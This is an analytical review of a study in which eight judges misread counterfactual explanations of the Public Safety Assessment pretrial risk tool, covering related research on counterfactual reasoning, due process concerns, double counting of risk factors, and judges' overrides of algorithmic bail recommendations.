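The revised instructions had problems too. On the screen, they described the alternative defendants as versions that "aren't true but could be true". A judge used to incomplete records might take "could be true" to mean that nobody had checked yet. The instructions also told judges that the boxes would help them see the importance of each factor. Xuan and colleagues say a counterfactual can't support that inference. For instance, McGrath's explanation leaves out felony convictions, though they raise some other defendants' scores.

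### Wording and the way people process hypotheticals

The lines inside the boxes used the present tense. In McGrath's explanation, the recommendation increases from D to F if his pending charge "changes from No → Yes". The word "hypothetically" appeared in a paragraph above the boxes, but not in the lines.

Research on how people understand conditionals suggests that this wording may have mattered. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compares two sentences. When people read "If I had had extra time I would have got high marks", they think from the start of both the imagined possibility, with extra time and high marks, and the real one, with neither. When they read "If I had extra time, I got high marks", they at first think only of the possibility with both. The grammar of the first sentence signals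 that the event didn't happen, and the lines in the judges' boxes lacked that signal. A line such as "the recommendation would have been F if he had had a pending charge" would have included it, but the researchers tested only one wording.

Better grammar might not have helped everyone. *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals* (Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues, 2019) tracked people's eyes as they looked at four pictures and heard sentences such as "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears". One picture showed an orange and a pear, and another showed the same fruit crossed out. Some participants looked at both, and turned to the crossed-out fruit more often within half a second, which suggests that they quickly worked out that there were no oranges or pears. Others looked only at the fruit that wasn't crossed out.

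*“Looking at” Negation* notes that a counterfactual describes the imagined situation and leaves the listener to supply the facts, which could explain this difference. The eye movements suggest that people differ in how much attention they give to those facts, though a person who looks only at the oranges may still know that there weren't any. The judges had the facts in the blue boxes further up the page, but they had to connect them with the red boxes themselves.

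Other experiments show that people can learn from counterfactual explanations. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether a simulated app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. People who saw counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk one unit less, predicted correctly 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people who saw no explanation. People who saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", scored 61.4 percent, which was not significantly different from either group.

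The participants were also more accurate with facts that had two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, than with quantities such as body weight. Most of the PSA's nine factors are yes-or-no facts, and the others have only three possible values, so the kind of facts in the boxes is unlikely to explain the judges' trouble.

Seeing changes in both directions doesn't necessarily confuse people either. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, had 161 people play a game in which they chose plants to feed aliens. One group of players regularly saw a choice that would have given a better result and one that would have given a worse result. In the last five of the 12 rounds, this group did better than players who saw no explanations, though players who saw only better choices did best.

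The game differed from the judges' task in ways that probably helped the players. Its feedback began "Your result would have been" and was about a choice the player had just made and would soon make again. The judges were reading about a stranger's record, which neither they nor the defendant could change.

None of these experiments tested whether people mistake hypothetical changes for real ones, as the judges did. Warren and colleagues asked people to predict the app's answers, not to decide what to do about John. In one of Celar and Byrne's experiments, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle a chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often after they saw counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. But they were deciding about new cases, with no explanation on the screen, so they had no hypothetical facts to confuse with real ones.

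The closest parallel is Tešić and Hahn's (2022) *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. In their first experiment, 93 people gave advice to Tom, an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. Some of them saw explanations from an AI system that predicted salaries, such as that it would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. These people were more willing to recommend that Tom make the change described than people who saw only the prediction. But they didn't expect facts such as owning a plant to be any better at predicting salaries. In a second experiment, reminding people that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

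These participants knew that Tom didn't own a plant, so their mistake differed from the judges'. But in both studies people took a statement about a model as information about the world. Yacoby and colleagues explain the judges' confusion similarly, saying that the judges thought they were learning about the defendant from boxes that described the tool.

### Other possible causes

The survey may have encouraged the misreading. Judges gave a decision, saw "additional information", and then had to give the decision again. People who are asked the same question again after being told something new usually assume that the new information is meant to matter. The instruction to use only what was on the screen would have strengthened that impression. This explanation fits the judge who felt "supposed to assume" a change.

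The judges' experience with the PSA may also have led them to read hypothetical changes as real. The reports they knew from their own courts contained facts about a defendant, scores and a recommendation, but no hypothetical facts. A judge who sees "pending charge" on such a report has good reason to think the defendant has one. The researchers recognize this problem and hoped the second round's training would deal with it.

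The researchers kept the changed values close to the real ones to make the explanations intuitive, but this may also have made the changes easier to mistake for facts. A change from two missed hearings to one, for example, looks like a clerk's correction. Closeness may also be a poor guide to what people find useful. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a notable mismatch between standard measures, including closeness, and the explanations users preferred.

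The researchers suspect that legal training led the judges to read the changes this way. Lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant had a different past. The study had no comparison group of non-lawyers, so it can't show whether judges are unusual in this respect. Other professionals also find counterfactuals difficult. In interviews for *Beyond Correlation* (2024), four of six data visualization experts struggled with the definitions even after seeing examples.

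People may find it easier to keep a hypothetical change separate from the facts when they make the change themselves, because they know the original hasn't changed. The judges saw changes that someone else had already made. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), users could edit a photograph of a bird and see how a computer vision model's output changed. They found this overwhelming because several things could change at once, but some who had been confused by a fixed explanation used the edits to work out what it meant.

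The wording of the boxes and the repeated question seem the most likely causes of the mistake. Both stayed the same across the two rounds, and the mistake persisted even though the training improved. This evidence is only circumstantial, since the researchers never varied either the wording or the question.

Recent research has mostly not measured whether people read hypothetical changes as real ones. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated explanations on qualities such as how understandable and satisfying they were. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares how several kinds of explanation affect understanding and trust. A judge who mistook the boxes for updates to the record might well have rated them perfectly understandable.

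### The danger of a hypothetical conviction

Due process is the constitutional requirement that the government follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty. Yacoby and colleagues warn that a judge who detained a defendant because of a hypothetical conviction in an explanation would probably violate this requirement.

One of the study's example cases shows how this could happen. A defendant aged 21 or 22 faces a felony charge involving marijuana. He has never been sentenced to incarceration, and the tool recommends option D, release with a meeting every two weeks. According to the explanation, the recommendation would rise to F, against release, if "prior sentence to incarceration" changed from no to yes. A judge who mistook this for an update to the case would believe that the defendant had been sentenced to incarceration before and that the tool advised against releasing him.

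The box for more restrictive recommendations always carries this risk, because it lists facts that would count against the defendant but aren't true of him. The defense lawyer can't challenge a mistake that the judge makes silently while reading a screen, as he or she could if a prosecutor made a false statement aloud. A hearing of about five minutes also leaves little time for anyone to notice the mistake. The federal bail statute sets a standard of clear and convincing evidence, which a conviction that never happened could not meet.

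The mistake can also favor the defendant. A judge who believes a defendant missed one hearing instead of two may order too little supervision. That wouldn't deprive the defendant of liberty, but the decision would still be based on a misreading of the defendant's record.

### How much eight judges can show

All eight judges made the mistake, which is strong evidence that it isn't rare but weaker evidence of how common it is among judges in general. If 69 percent of all judges would misread these boxes, all eight judges in a random sample would misread them about one time in twenty. This sample also wasn't random, since some of the judges came through referrals, and colleagues may share habits and opinions.

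The study also tested only one display, and Yacoby and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have caused some of the confusion. The judges had no lawyers to question and no real defendant whose freedom was at stake. They might have read more carefully in court, or less carefully with a full list of cases. All the defendants were men charged with non-violent crimes, so the study doesn't show how judges would react to a hypothetical change in a violent case.

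The researchers included a test for racial bias but report no result from it. Each survey contained two defendants who were identical except for their race and name, placed apart so that the judge wouldn't compare them directly. Since the judges completed only 4.4 of the six cases on average, some may never have reached the second defendant in the pair. Even all eight comparisons would have been too few to reveal anything but a very large difference. It remains unknown whether judges are quicker to believe a hypothetical conviction when the defendant is Black.

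## Second response: judges understood the explanation and set it aside

Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they kept or restored their first decisions. According to Yacoby and colleagues, the judges said their role was to decide about the actual defendant. The paper's title is a question one judge asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"

### What the question assumes

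The judge's question implies that a release decision should depend on facts about the defendant, and that the explanation gives no reason to decide differently because it adds no such facts.

An explanation can matter even though it adds no facts about the defendant, because judges also have to decide how far to trust what they are told. Suppose a witness says she saw Jay McGrath, the sample defendant, across a dark street, then admits she wasn't wearing her glasses. The court has learned nothing new about McGrath, but it has less reason to believe the witness and may well decide differently.

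If a judge gives a tool's recommendation some weight, information about how the tool reached it could change how much weight it deserves, as with testimony. The explanation therefore matters only to a judge who relies on the recommendation at least a little, and only if it affects how much to rely on it in this case.

Learning that a risk score depends on a particular fact often doesn't give a judge a reason to decide differently. Suppose a judge is told that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would have made a different recommendation for a man with one missed hearing. This isn't a fault in the PSA, since a tool that predicts missed hearings should respond to them. A witness's poor eyesight, by contrast, is a reason to doubt an identification because it is a known cause of mistakes. To depart from the PSA's recommendation, the judge needs some further reason to think that the fact it relied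 on is wrong, misleading or overweighted.

### Hypotheticals that lawyers already use

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that the judges' legal training prepared them for a different kind of counterfactual. Law students learn the "but-for" test of causation. Suppose an unlicensed driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The court asks whether the cyclist would have been hurt if the driver had stopped. She wouldn't have been, so running the light was a cause of her injury. A licensed driver who ran the light would have hit her too, so the missing license was not a cause.

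Courts use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused the harm, while the explanations in the study changed details in a fixed record to show how a formula works. The researchers hypothesized that judges had no practice using this second kind of hypothetical and saw no place for it in their decision.

The hypothesis is plausible, but a fixed past can't be the whole difference, because the driver can't go back and stop at the light either. Lawyers also sometimes ask how a decision would have gone with different inputs. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a judge who finds that a police officer knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in a search warrant application sets the statement aside and asks whether the rest would still have justified the warrant. Appeals courts ask a similar question when a jury has heard evidence it should not have heard.

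These questions have nearly the same form as a line in McGrath's explanation. The judge takes out one input and checks whether the result still stands. A judge does this for a warrant because someone has shown that the input is bad. Nobody had shown the eight judges that any input about the defendants in the survey was bad.

People without legal training sometimes dismiss counterfactual explanations too. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 online participants, mostly non-experts, to rate how likely real defendants were to commit another crime before trial. Some who saw counterfactual explanations ignored them. One complained that they showed how the algorithm "could have decided differently" but not why it had decided as it did. Lawyers may still be more inclined to react this way.

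### Other reasons the judges might have had

The judges may have relied so little on the recommendation that an explanation of it had nothing to change. Some research on courts makes this plausible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had, at most, modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, largely for organizational reasons and not because they distrusted technology. The judges she interviewed probably knew more about such tools than most judges do, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain it.

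But the eight judges in the 2022 survey gave a mix of reasons for following the PSA's advice and for ignoring it. In the first randomized trial of the PSA in a real court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Some of those judges would have chosen the same option without the tool, so that figure doesn't measure how often they relied on it. The 2022 survey can't separate agreement from reliance either, because the judges saw the recommendation before giving their first answer. Low reliance could explain some of the judges' responses, but probably not all eight.

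Too little training is a less convincing reason for setting the explanations aside. The second group of judges had more coaching and understood the boxes sooner, but set them aside just as the first group had. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants each rated 30 defendants with a tutorial available throughout, and some still found the explanations irrelevant. An hour isn't long, though, and a judge might need to see a few cases in which an explanation made a difference before looking for others.

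The researchers' corrections may also have had some influence. A judge who has just heard that a change was only hypothetical may conclude that the researcher expects the original answer. Judges had also given that answer aloud a few minutes earlier, and people don't like to seem inconsistent. These reasons could explain why a judge restored an earlier decision, but they are less convincing for later cases, where the judge understood the boxes without help.

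The judges most likely set the explanation aside because they had nothing to use it for. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) cites evidence that explanations support better reliance on AI when people engage with them enough to check the AI's decision. A judge could not use the boxes to check whether D was right for McGrath, because the boxes showed what the tool would have recommended for men with slightly different records, and the judge had no independent answer for those men either.

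Counterfactuals are more obviously useful when the reader can act on them, as a rejected loan applicant can. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of what automated devices do in homes and offices. In one of its six scenes, nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, and the two kinds of explanation differed only in wording. McGrath's record can't be changed either. If a judge accepts that record and knows that the missed hearings counted heavily against McGrath, learning that one missed hearing instead of two would have led to B adds little.

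This account and the researchers' hypothesis may both be partly true. Researchers could test them by giving judges and non-lawyers a case with a good reason to doubt one of the inputs. If both groups used the explanation, it would be more likely that judges in the original survey set it aside because it wasn't useful there. If only the non-lawyers used it, legal training would look more important.

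### When an explanation should change a decision

Suppose McGrath's lawyer tells the judge that McGrath missed one of his two recent hearings because he was in the hospital, and produces the discharge papers. The PSA has no input for the reason someone missed court, so it still counts the hearing if the court issued a warrant at the time. The judge has good reason to think the missed hearing is weak evidence of whether McGrath will come back.

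The explanation gives B as the result for one missed hearing instead of two. The judge can therefore treat B as the tool's advice for a man with McGrath's record, not counting the hearing he couldn't attend.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation helps show what the explanation adds. They write the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is relevant information that the tool doesn't have, and ε is noise, such as a defendant's manner in court or the judge's fatigue. The discharge papers belong to U. They give the judge a reason to doubt one of the facts in X, and the explanation supplies the tool's output for a corrected set of facts, X′. Because of the papers, X′ may describe McGrath more accurately than his official record does, whereas otherwise it would describe an imaginary defendant.

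The next table shows what happens to McGrath's recommendation if the judge discounts different facts. The last two rows were calculated from the published points and the matrix given earlier.

| Fact the judge discounts | Recommendation without it | Listed in the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| One of exactly two recent missed hearings | B | Yes |
| The past sentence to incarceration | C | Yes |
| The missed hearing from more than two years ago | D | No, because nothing changes |
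| One recent missed hearing and the incarceration | B | No, because two facts change |

If the hospital stay had caused the older missed hearing instead, the recommendation would have remained D. Knowing this could save the court an argument about a fact that doesn't affect the tool's advice, although the judge might still care about it. The first row also depends on McGrath having missed exactly two recent hearings. The PSA records "two or more", so if he had missed three, discounting one would not change his category or the recommendation.

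The last row shows a limit of explanations that change one fact at a time. A judge who doubted both the missed hearing and the incarceration might add the two improvements together and expect option A, but the tool would still recommend B.

Even in the hospital case, the explanation adds only a little. A judge who saw the discharge papers would probably find D too strict anyway. The explanation gives a rough measure of how much too strict, by showing that the tool would have given B, not just C. A clerk could get the same answer by running the PSA again with one missed hearing.

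The case for ignoring the explanation is much stronger when the judge has no reason to doubt any input. The judge can then assume that McGrath missed both hearings without a good excuse, and the tool's more lenient recommendation for a man who missed only one is no reason to treat McGrath more leniently. The explanation is equally irrelevant to a judge who gives the recommendation no weight, because that judge's decision doesn't depend on how the tool reached its recommendation.

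In a few cases between these extremes, a judge may accept that a fact is true but think the tool gives it too much weight. For example, the tool recommends E for a 22-year-old with McGrath's record. If local evidence showed that age hardly predicted missed hearings or new arrests, the judge could look up the tool's recommendation for a 23-year-old with the same record, which is D.

A fact can also be true but close to a cutoff. One participant in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues usually lowered their rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the algorithm's score would have fallen. This makes some sense, since a defendant's risk doesn't change much on their 23rd birthday. But the same reasoning should raise the rating of a defendant who has just passed the cutoff. McGrath had turned 23 only a month before his arrest, so his recommendation would move up toward E. A judge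 who used cutoffs only to be lenient, or only to be strict, would be using the explanation to support a preference they already had.

An explanation can sometimes show that the model itself scores people oddly. Another participant noticed that the algorithm would have given a defendant a lower risk score if he had had more juvenile misdemeanor charges, which is a reason to distrust the model even if every fact about the defendant is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues had trained a machine learning model, which can pick up such patterns from its data. The PSA can't produce this particular error because its tables only add points for a longer record, so the judges had less to discover than people using a more complicated tool might.

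In most of the survey's cases, ignoring the explanation wasn't a mistake, because the judges had only the information on the screen and no lawyer was there to dispute a missed hearing or produce discharge papers. Judges could still have objected to a factor's weight or distrusted a sharp cutoff, but they didn't have to.

In court, the same habit could lead a judge to miss useful information. Some defendants have excuses for missed hearings, and some court records contain errors. The study didn't test whether the judges would have ignored an explanation in those circumstances.

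### A judge who saw a possible use

One judge, P4 in the paper's numbering, came closest to disagreeing with the others. P4 said that a large jump in the recommendation after a single change would raise doubts about the tool, and could also imagine using the most sensitive factors to guide questions in a live hearing.

P4's doubt about large jumps resembles what the researchers had hoped judges would think, but the number of letters in a jump is an unreliable guide to the change in risk. McGrath's possible moves from D to B and from D to F both skip one letter, but in the data used to build the PSA, the new-arrest rate differs by 7 percentage points for the first and 18 for the second. A judge who relied on the letters could wrongly distrust both jumps equally.

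Any tool with cutoffs will also produce some jumps, even if its scores predict well. And if P4 trusted the recommendation less, they couldn't tell from the jump alone whether the recommendation was too strict or too lenient. They would have to rely on their own view of the case, which might lead to the same decision as before.

Suggesting questions for judges to ask is more promising because it would help them find the missing reason to doubt an input. In McGrath's hearing, P4 might ask why McGrath missed the recent hearings and whether his incarceration record was correct. If he missed them because he was in the hospital, the explanation would already show how the recommendation would change. Judges have only a few minutes for each defendant, so guidance on what to ask first could be valuable.

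A judge who asked only about sensitive factors would also fail to ask about violent convictions in McGrath's case, because his explanation leaves them out. The list of sensitive factors could suggest extra questions, but it would be a poor substitute for the judge's own questions.

P4 was describing what they might do in a courtroom, not what they did in the survey. The explanations didn't change P4's decisions either.

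### Later studies

No study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with judges, lawyers or court staff. The finding that judges set these explanations aside is therefore still based on the original eight judges.

The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest later test. It used records from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and a new model with an AUC of 0.68, similar to the PSA's. Participants saw the defendant's profile alone, the profile with the model's score, or the profile and score with one of four kinds of explanation. The counterfactual explanations showed three altered versions of the defendant that would have moved the score from high risk to low or medium, or the reverse.

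The researchers measured how much each kind of help improved people's predictions:

Gain = (S_t − S_B) / (S_R − S_B)

S_t is the average accuracy score of people who received a given kind of help, S_B is the average for people who saw only the profile, and S_R is the model's own accuracy score. A gain of 0 means the help made no difference, and a gain of 1 means people did as well as the model. The risk score without an explanation produced a gain of 0.56. Adding counterfactuals that could change any of the model's six inputs produced a gain of 0.45, and limiting the changes to three of those inputs produced a gain of 0.38. None of the explanations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the risk score alone.

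On the cases where the model was wrong, however, people who saw the more varied counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw only the score. The other three kinds of explanation had no such effect. Helping people catch a tool's mistakes is one of the main purposes of explanations, so this result counts against any general claim that counterfactuals are useless. But it is one positive result among many comparisons and could be due to chance. The participants could also use the information more easily than the judges could, because they were estimating risk on a scale from 0 to 10 and could adjust their estimate by a point, while the judges were choosing how much to restrict someone's freedom.

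*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment further from the judges' situation, in which 48 people recruited online made parole decisions with AI recommendations and explanations related to the fairness of the advice. According to the title, the explanations improved fairness, but they were not counterfactuals about a defendant's record, and the researchers simulated them with a random number generator. The result can't show whether a judge would use the boxes in the 2022 study.

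Evidence from legal experts comes from a different setting, lending. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in European data protection law to assess explanations of a refused loan. Nine completed a questionnaire as if they were a bank's internal legal consultant, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Those who saw tables of counterfactual examples disagreed about how easy the tables were to understand. A small majority thought the tables would help a customer contest the decision, but the group considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

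One expert pointed out that customers could use the examples to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another objected that counterfactuals nobody could act on didn't match "my intuition of what an explanation is". The judges reacted similarly, although none of these experts had to decide whether to grant the loan. Their answers suggest that lawyers can see a use for counterfactuals when they think about the person affected by a decision instead of the person making it.

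European law treats explanations in much the same way. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, explain that the EU's top court has said the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest automated decisions. The EU's AI Act extends a similar right to people affected by systems that assist judges. In an American bail hearing, McGrath's lawyer is the person most likely to know about his hospital stay, and could use the explanation to argue for a monthly phone call instead of meetings every two weeks.

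## What judges rely on: the charge, the record and the facts of the case

The eight judges first decided each case from the charge, the defendant's record and the PSA report, before seeing any explanation. They talked through these decisions aloud, so their remarks show what they believe they rely on when they use the PSA as they ordinarily would. When they later disregarded the explanations, they returned to the same facts. One judge, P7, kept the original answer because it was based mostly on the charge and the lack of missed hearings.

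### What the eight judges looked at first

Yacoby and colleagues report that the judges began with the violence flag and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor. They then scanned the risk factors for anything unusual or inconsistent and moved on to the recommendation. The PSA's scoring formula doesn't distinguish felony charges from misdemeanors, so the judges started partly with a fact that the scores don't reflect.

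Some judges gave the risk factors more importance than this summary suggests. P4 considered them the most important part of the report, especially pending charges, missed hearings and violent offenses, and put the scores second. P1 gave the scores only "a glance". P5 wanted to know whether there was a victim and whether anyone had died, and would probably hold a person accused of a sexual offense on a high bond even if the PSA recommended release. P5 was describing decisions in court, since all the survey's cases were non-violent.

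P7 claimed never to look at the recommendations in court and called the PSA "totally, totally not valid for domestic violence cases". The PSA records whether a charge is violent, but nothing about the victim, past threats or whether the couple live together. Judges have good reason to want that information, but its absence doesn't show that the scores predict badly in these cases, and P7 offered no evidence that they do.

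P8 objected to a new-arrest score of 2 for a defendant aged 20 or younger with no record. Age alone produces that score. P8 seems to have thought that "new criminal activity", the report's name for this score, referred to the current charge rather than a possible future arrest. If so, a judge who regularly used the PSA had misunderstood what one of its two scores predicts.

The same judges also described following the tool. P2 accepted its advice when a score was 1 or 6, and went back to the individual risk factors when the score was 3, 4 or 5. P4 followed the matrix for consistency unless it differed greatly from P4's own view. P3, who believed trainers had asked judges to follow the recommendations, often did so even when the conditions seemed "a lot to ask someone to do". Judges who follow the tool for these reasons may impose conditions they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

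### Counting the same fact twice

A judge who looks at both the scores and the risk factors can easily count a fact twice. Jay McGrath, the sample defendant, has a failure-to-appear score of 5, and 4 of the 6 points behind it come from his recent missed hearings. If the judge accepts that score and then decides that McGrath needs stricter conditions because of the missed hearings, the judge has counted them once in the score and again in the adjustment.

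Suppose a defendant with no missed hearings has a 20 percent chance of missing court, or odds of 1 to 4, and a past missed hearing doubles the odds. The tool's estimate for someone with a missed hearing is then 2 to 4, or 33 percent. A judge who starts from that estimate and doubles the odds again for the same hearing gets 4 to 4, or 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but a judge who adjusts the estimate for any fact that the tool already weighs correctly counts that fact twice in the same way.

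A judge who ignores the score and uses only the risk factors, roughly as P1 described doing, counts each fact once. P2's habit with middling scores carries more risk of double counting, because P2 goes back to the facts that produced the score. But a judge may have good reason to give a fact extra weight if the tool records it too crudely or underweights it. The next table shows how this applies to several facts a judge might consider.

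| Fact the judge considers | How the PSA uses it | Effect of adding it to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed hearings in the past two years | Adds points to both scores | Counts the hearings twice |
| Three more missed hearings in the same period | Ignores them, because the top category is "two or more" | Adds new information |
| The current charge is a felony | Ignores it | Adds new information, which may or may not predict anything |
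| The victim describes recent threats | Ignores it | Adds new information |

Court records contain some evidence of double counting. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's own tool, like the PSA, produces two scores from 1 to 6. When defendants had the same detailed risk score, judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole, even though the score already included that status.

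The judges may have believed the tool gave probation and parole too little weight. To test whether adjusting for such facts helped, the researchers built a model that weighed the recorded facts as the judges usually did. Releasing defendants according to that model would have led to slightly more missed hearings and new arrests than releasing the same number according to the tool. Taken together, the judges' adjustments for recorded facts therefore made their predictions slightly worse.

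### What judges elsewhere say

Other judges who use the PSA describe similar habits. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the tool early for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021). The title refers to a theory that judges usually reach a quick, intuitive answer, which they can then check and override by thinking more slowly. The researchers suggested that a risk score could prompt this slower thinking.

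The interviews didn't test the theory, and some of the answers fit it poorly. The judges who liked the PSA most tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and thought it would be more useful to younger colleagues. One judge expected the tool and judges together to do much better than either alone, and estimated that judges are right 50 percent of the time, the tool 60 percent, and the two together about 80 percent. The researchers hadn't measured any of these figures.

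The judges wanted to know what lay behind a record, such as whether a person who often missed court had an addiction. This could make them more lenient than the tool's recommendation. One judge thought it counterproductive that the tool scored people repeatedly charged with public nuisance offenses as very high risk, and was inclined to override recommendations against releasing them. In domestic violence cases, P7 and several other judges wanted more information, including police reports, the victim's statement and a lethality assessment, which estimates the danger that an abuser will kill.

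Surveys suggest that judges' decisions are usually close to the tool's advice. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele's group in which 63 percent of judges always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, and 79 percent always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent regularly decided in line with the tool without regularly agreeing with its scores. Some may have wanted to be consistent, like P4, or felt obliged to comply, like P3. Others may have disagreed with a score but found the recommended conditions reasonable.

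The 27 judges Esthappan interviewed, whose courts used various tools, said they relied on scores in some cases and dismissed them in others. One judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, as P2 did. Another used them when there was no time to read the file. A third dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history.

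Esthappan also watched this third judge in court. She decided six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, the public defender argued for release because the defendant had a low score. The judge interrupted to order detention, explaining that the charge, which involved a gun with an extended magazine, outweighed the score. Her decision in this case matched what she had told Esthappan months earlier, that such weapons worried her.

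Other judges used scores to defend decisions that might be unpopular. One admitted citing a favorable score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. In hearings, judges often announced that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, then said they were ruling "despite the" risk score when they departed from it. Esthappan argues that judges invoke scores selectively to make their decisions look legitimate. A judge may be blamed if someone released against a tool's recommendation is arrested again, but faces no comparable political consequence for ignoring a low score and ordering detention.

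Judges also sometimes don't use a tool because they barely know it exists. Only two of the 15 Pennsylvania judges in *Ghosting the Machine* regularly consulted the state's new sentencing tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. The tool showed judges only a small box that sometimes suggested getting "Additional Information", not a risk score. Several judges asked where on the form to find the box. Their lack of interest is weak evidence of how judges treat a PSA report, which puts the scores and recommendation in front of them.

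### Which facts drive decisions

Studies of court records can show which facts are associated with judges' decisions, whatever reasons the judges give. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2017) compared bail decisions with a machine learning model's predictions of missed hearings and new arrests. They concluded that judges treated "noise" as useful information.

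Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, describing the study, attribute much of the problem to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. They also released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. The eight judges in the 2022 study looked at the charge class first, which could therefore lead them to misjudge risk, but that study didn't follow real defendants to test this.

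Judges may also use fewer facts than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail, including criminal history, employment and local ties, but relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5 percent of participants. The rule was noncompensatory, meaning that once one fact settled the decision, no opposing evidence could change it. Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two British courts.

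Many of the facts in a bail case tend to occur together, so a rule with two factors can predict the decisions of a judge who considers ten. These results therefore don't prove that judges consciously follow such rules. Simple rules can also be accurate. But a judge who sincerely reports weighing everything may reach the same decisions as a rule based on one or two facts.

Some influences on judges' decisions, such as a defendant's appearance, would probably never appear on a judge's list of reasons. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used an algorithm to predict whom judges would jail from defendants' mug shots alone. The photographs accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in jailing decisions. None of the eight judges mentioned a defendant's appearance.

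Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges running for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote. The extra detention led to little change in missed hearings and arrests.

Overrides also vary with the defendant's characteristics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia, where age, employment, marital status and race all predicted departures from the tool's advice. Only race was associated with harsher decisions, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. The study concerns sentencing rather than pretrial decisions, but it shows how judges can introduce racial disparities when they depart from a tool's advice.

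### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override helps if the judge has noticed something that the tool missed. To test this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the tool had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores:

Difference = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

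Misconduct here means missing a hearing or being arrested again. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the tool. The judge and the tool are compared at the same release rate because a strict judge could otherwise look skillful just by releasing fewer people.

As with the data used to build the PSA, outcomes were missing for detained defendants. But in this city, judges were assigned to cases almost at random, and some released far more people than others. The researchers used outcomes in the more lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

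Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. About 90 percent of them did worse than the tool, and about 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10 percent of judges did better. The 69 percent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, but the finding that most judges did worse than the tool held under several other ways of calculating it.

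The more successful judges overrode the tool at least as often as the others and used the recorded facts in much the same way. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacked. The less successful judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these details did little to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained real warning signs, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant posed a threat to others.

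The less successful judges also reacted more to crimes by defendants in other cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more successful judges' rate hardly changed. Years of experience didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, although many interviewed judges believed that only their junior colleagues need a risk assessment tool. Former police officers were less likely to be in the more successful group.

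The judges in this study usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges who override a recommendation after the defendant's lawyer produces hospital discharge papers. They are more informative about judges who trust their own interpretation of a report that everyone else has also read.

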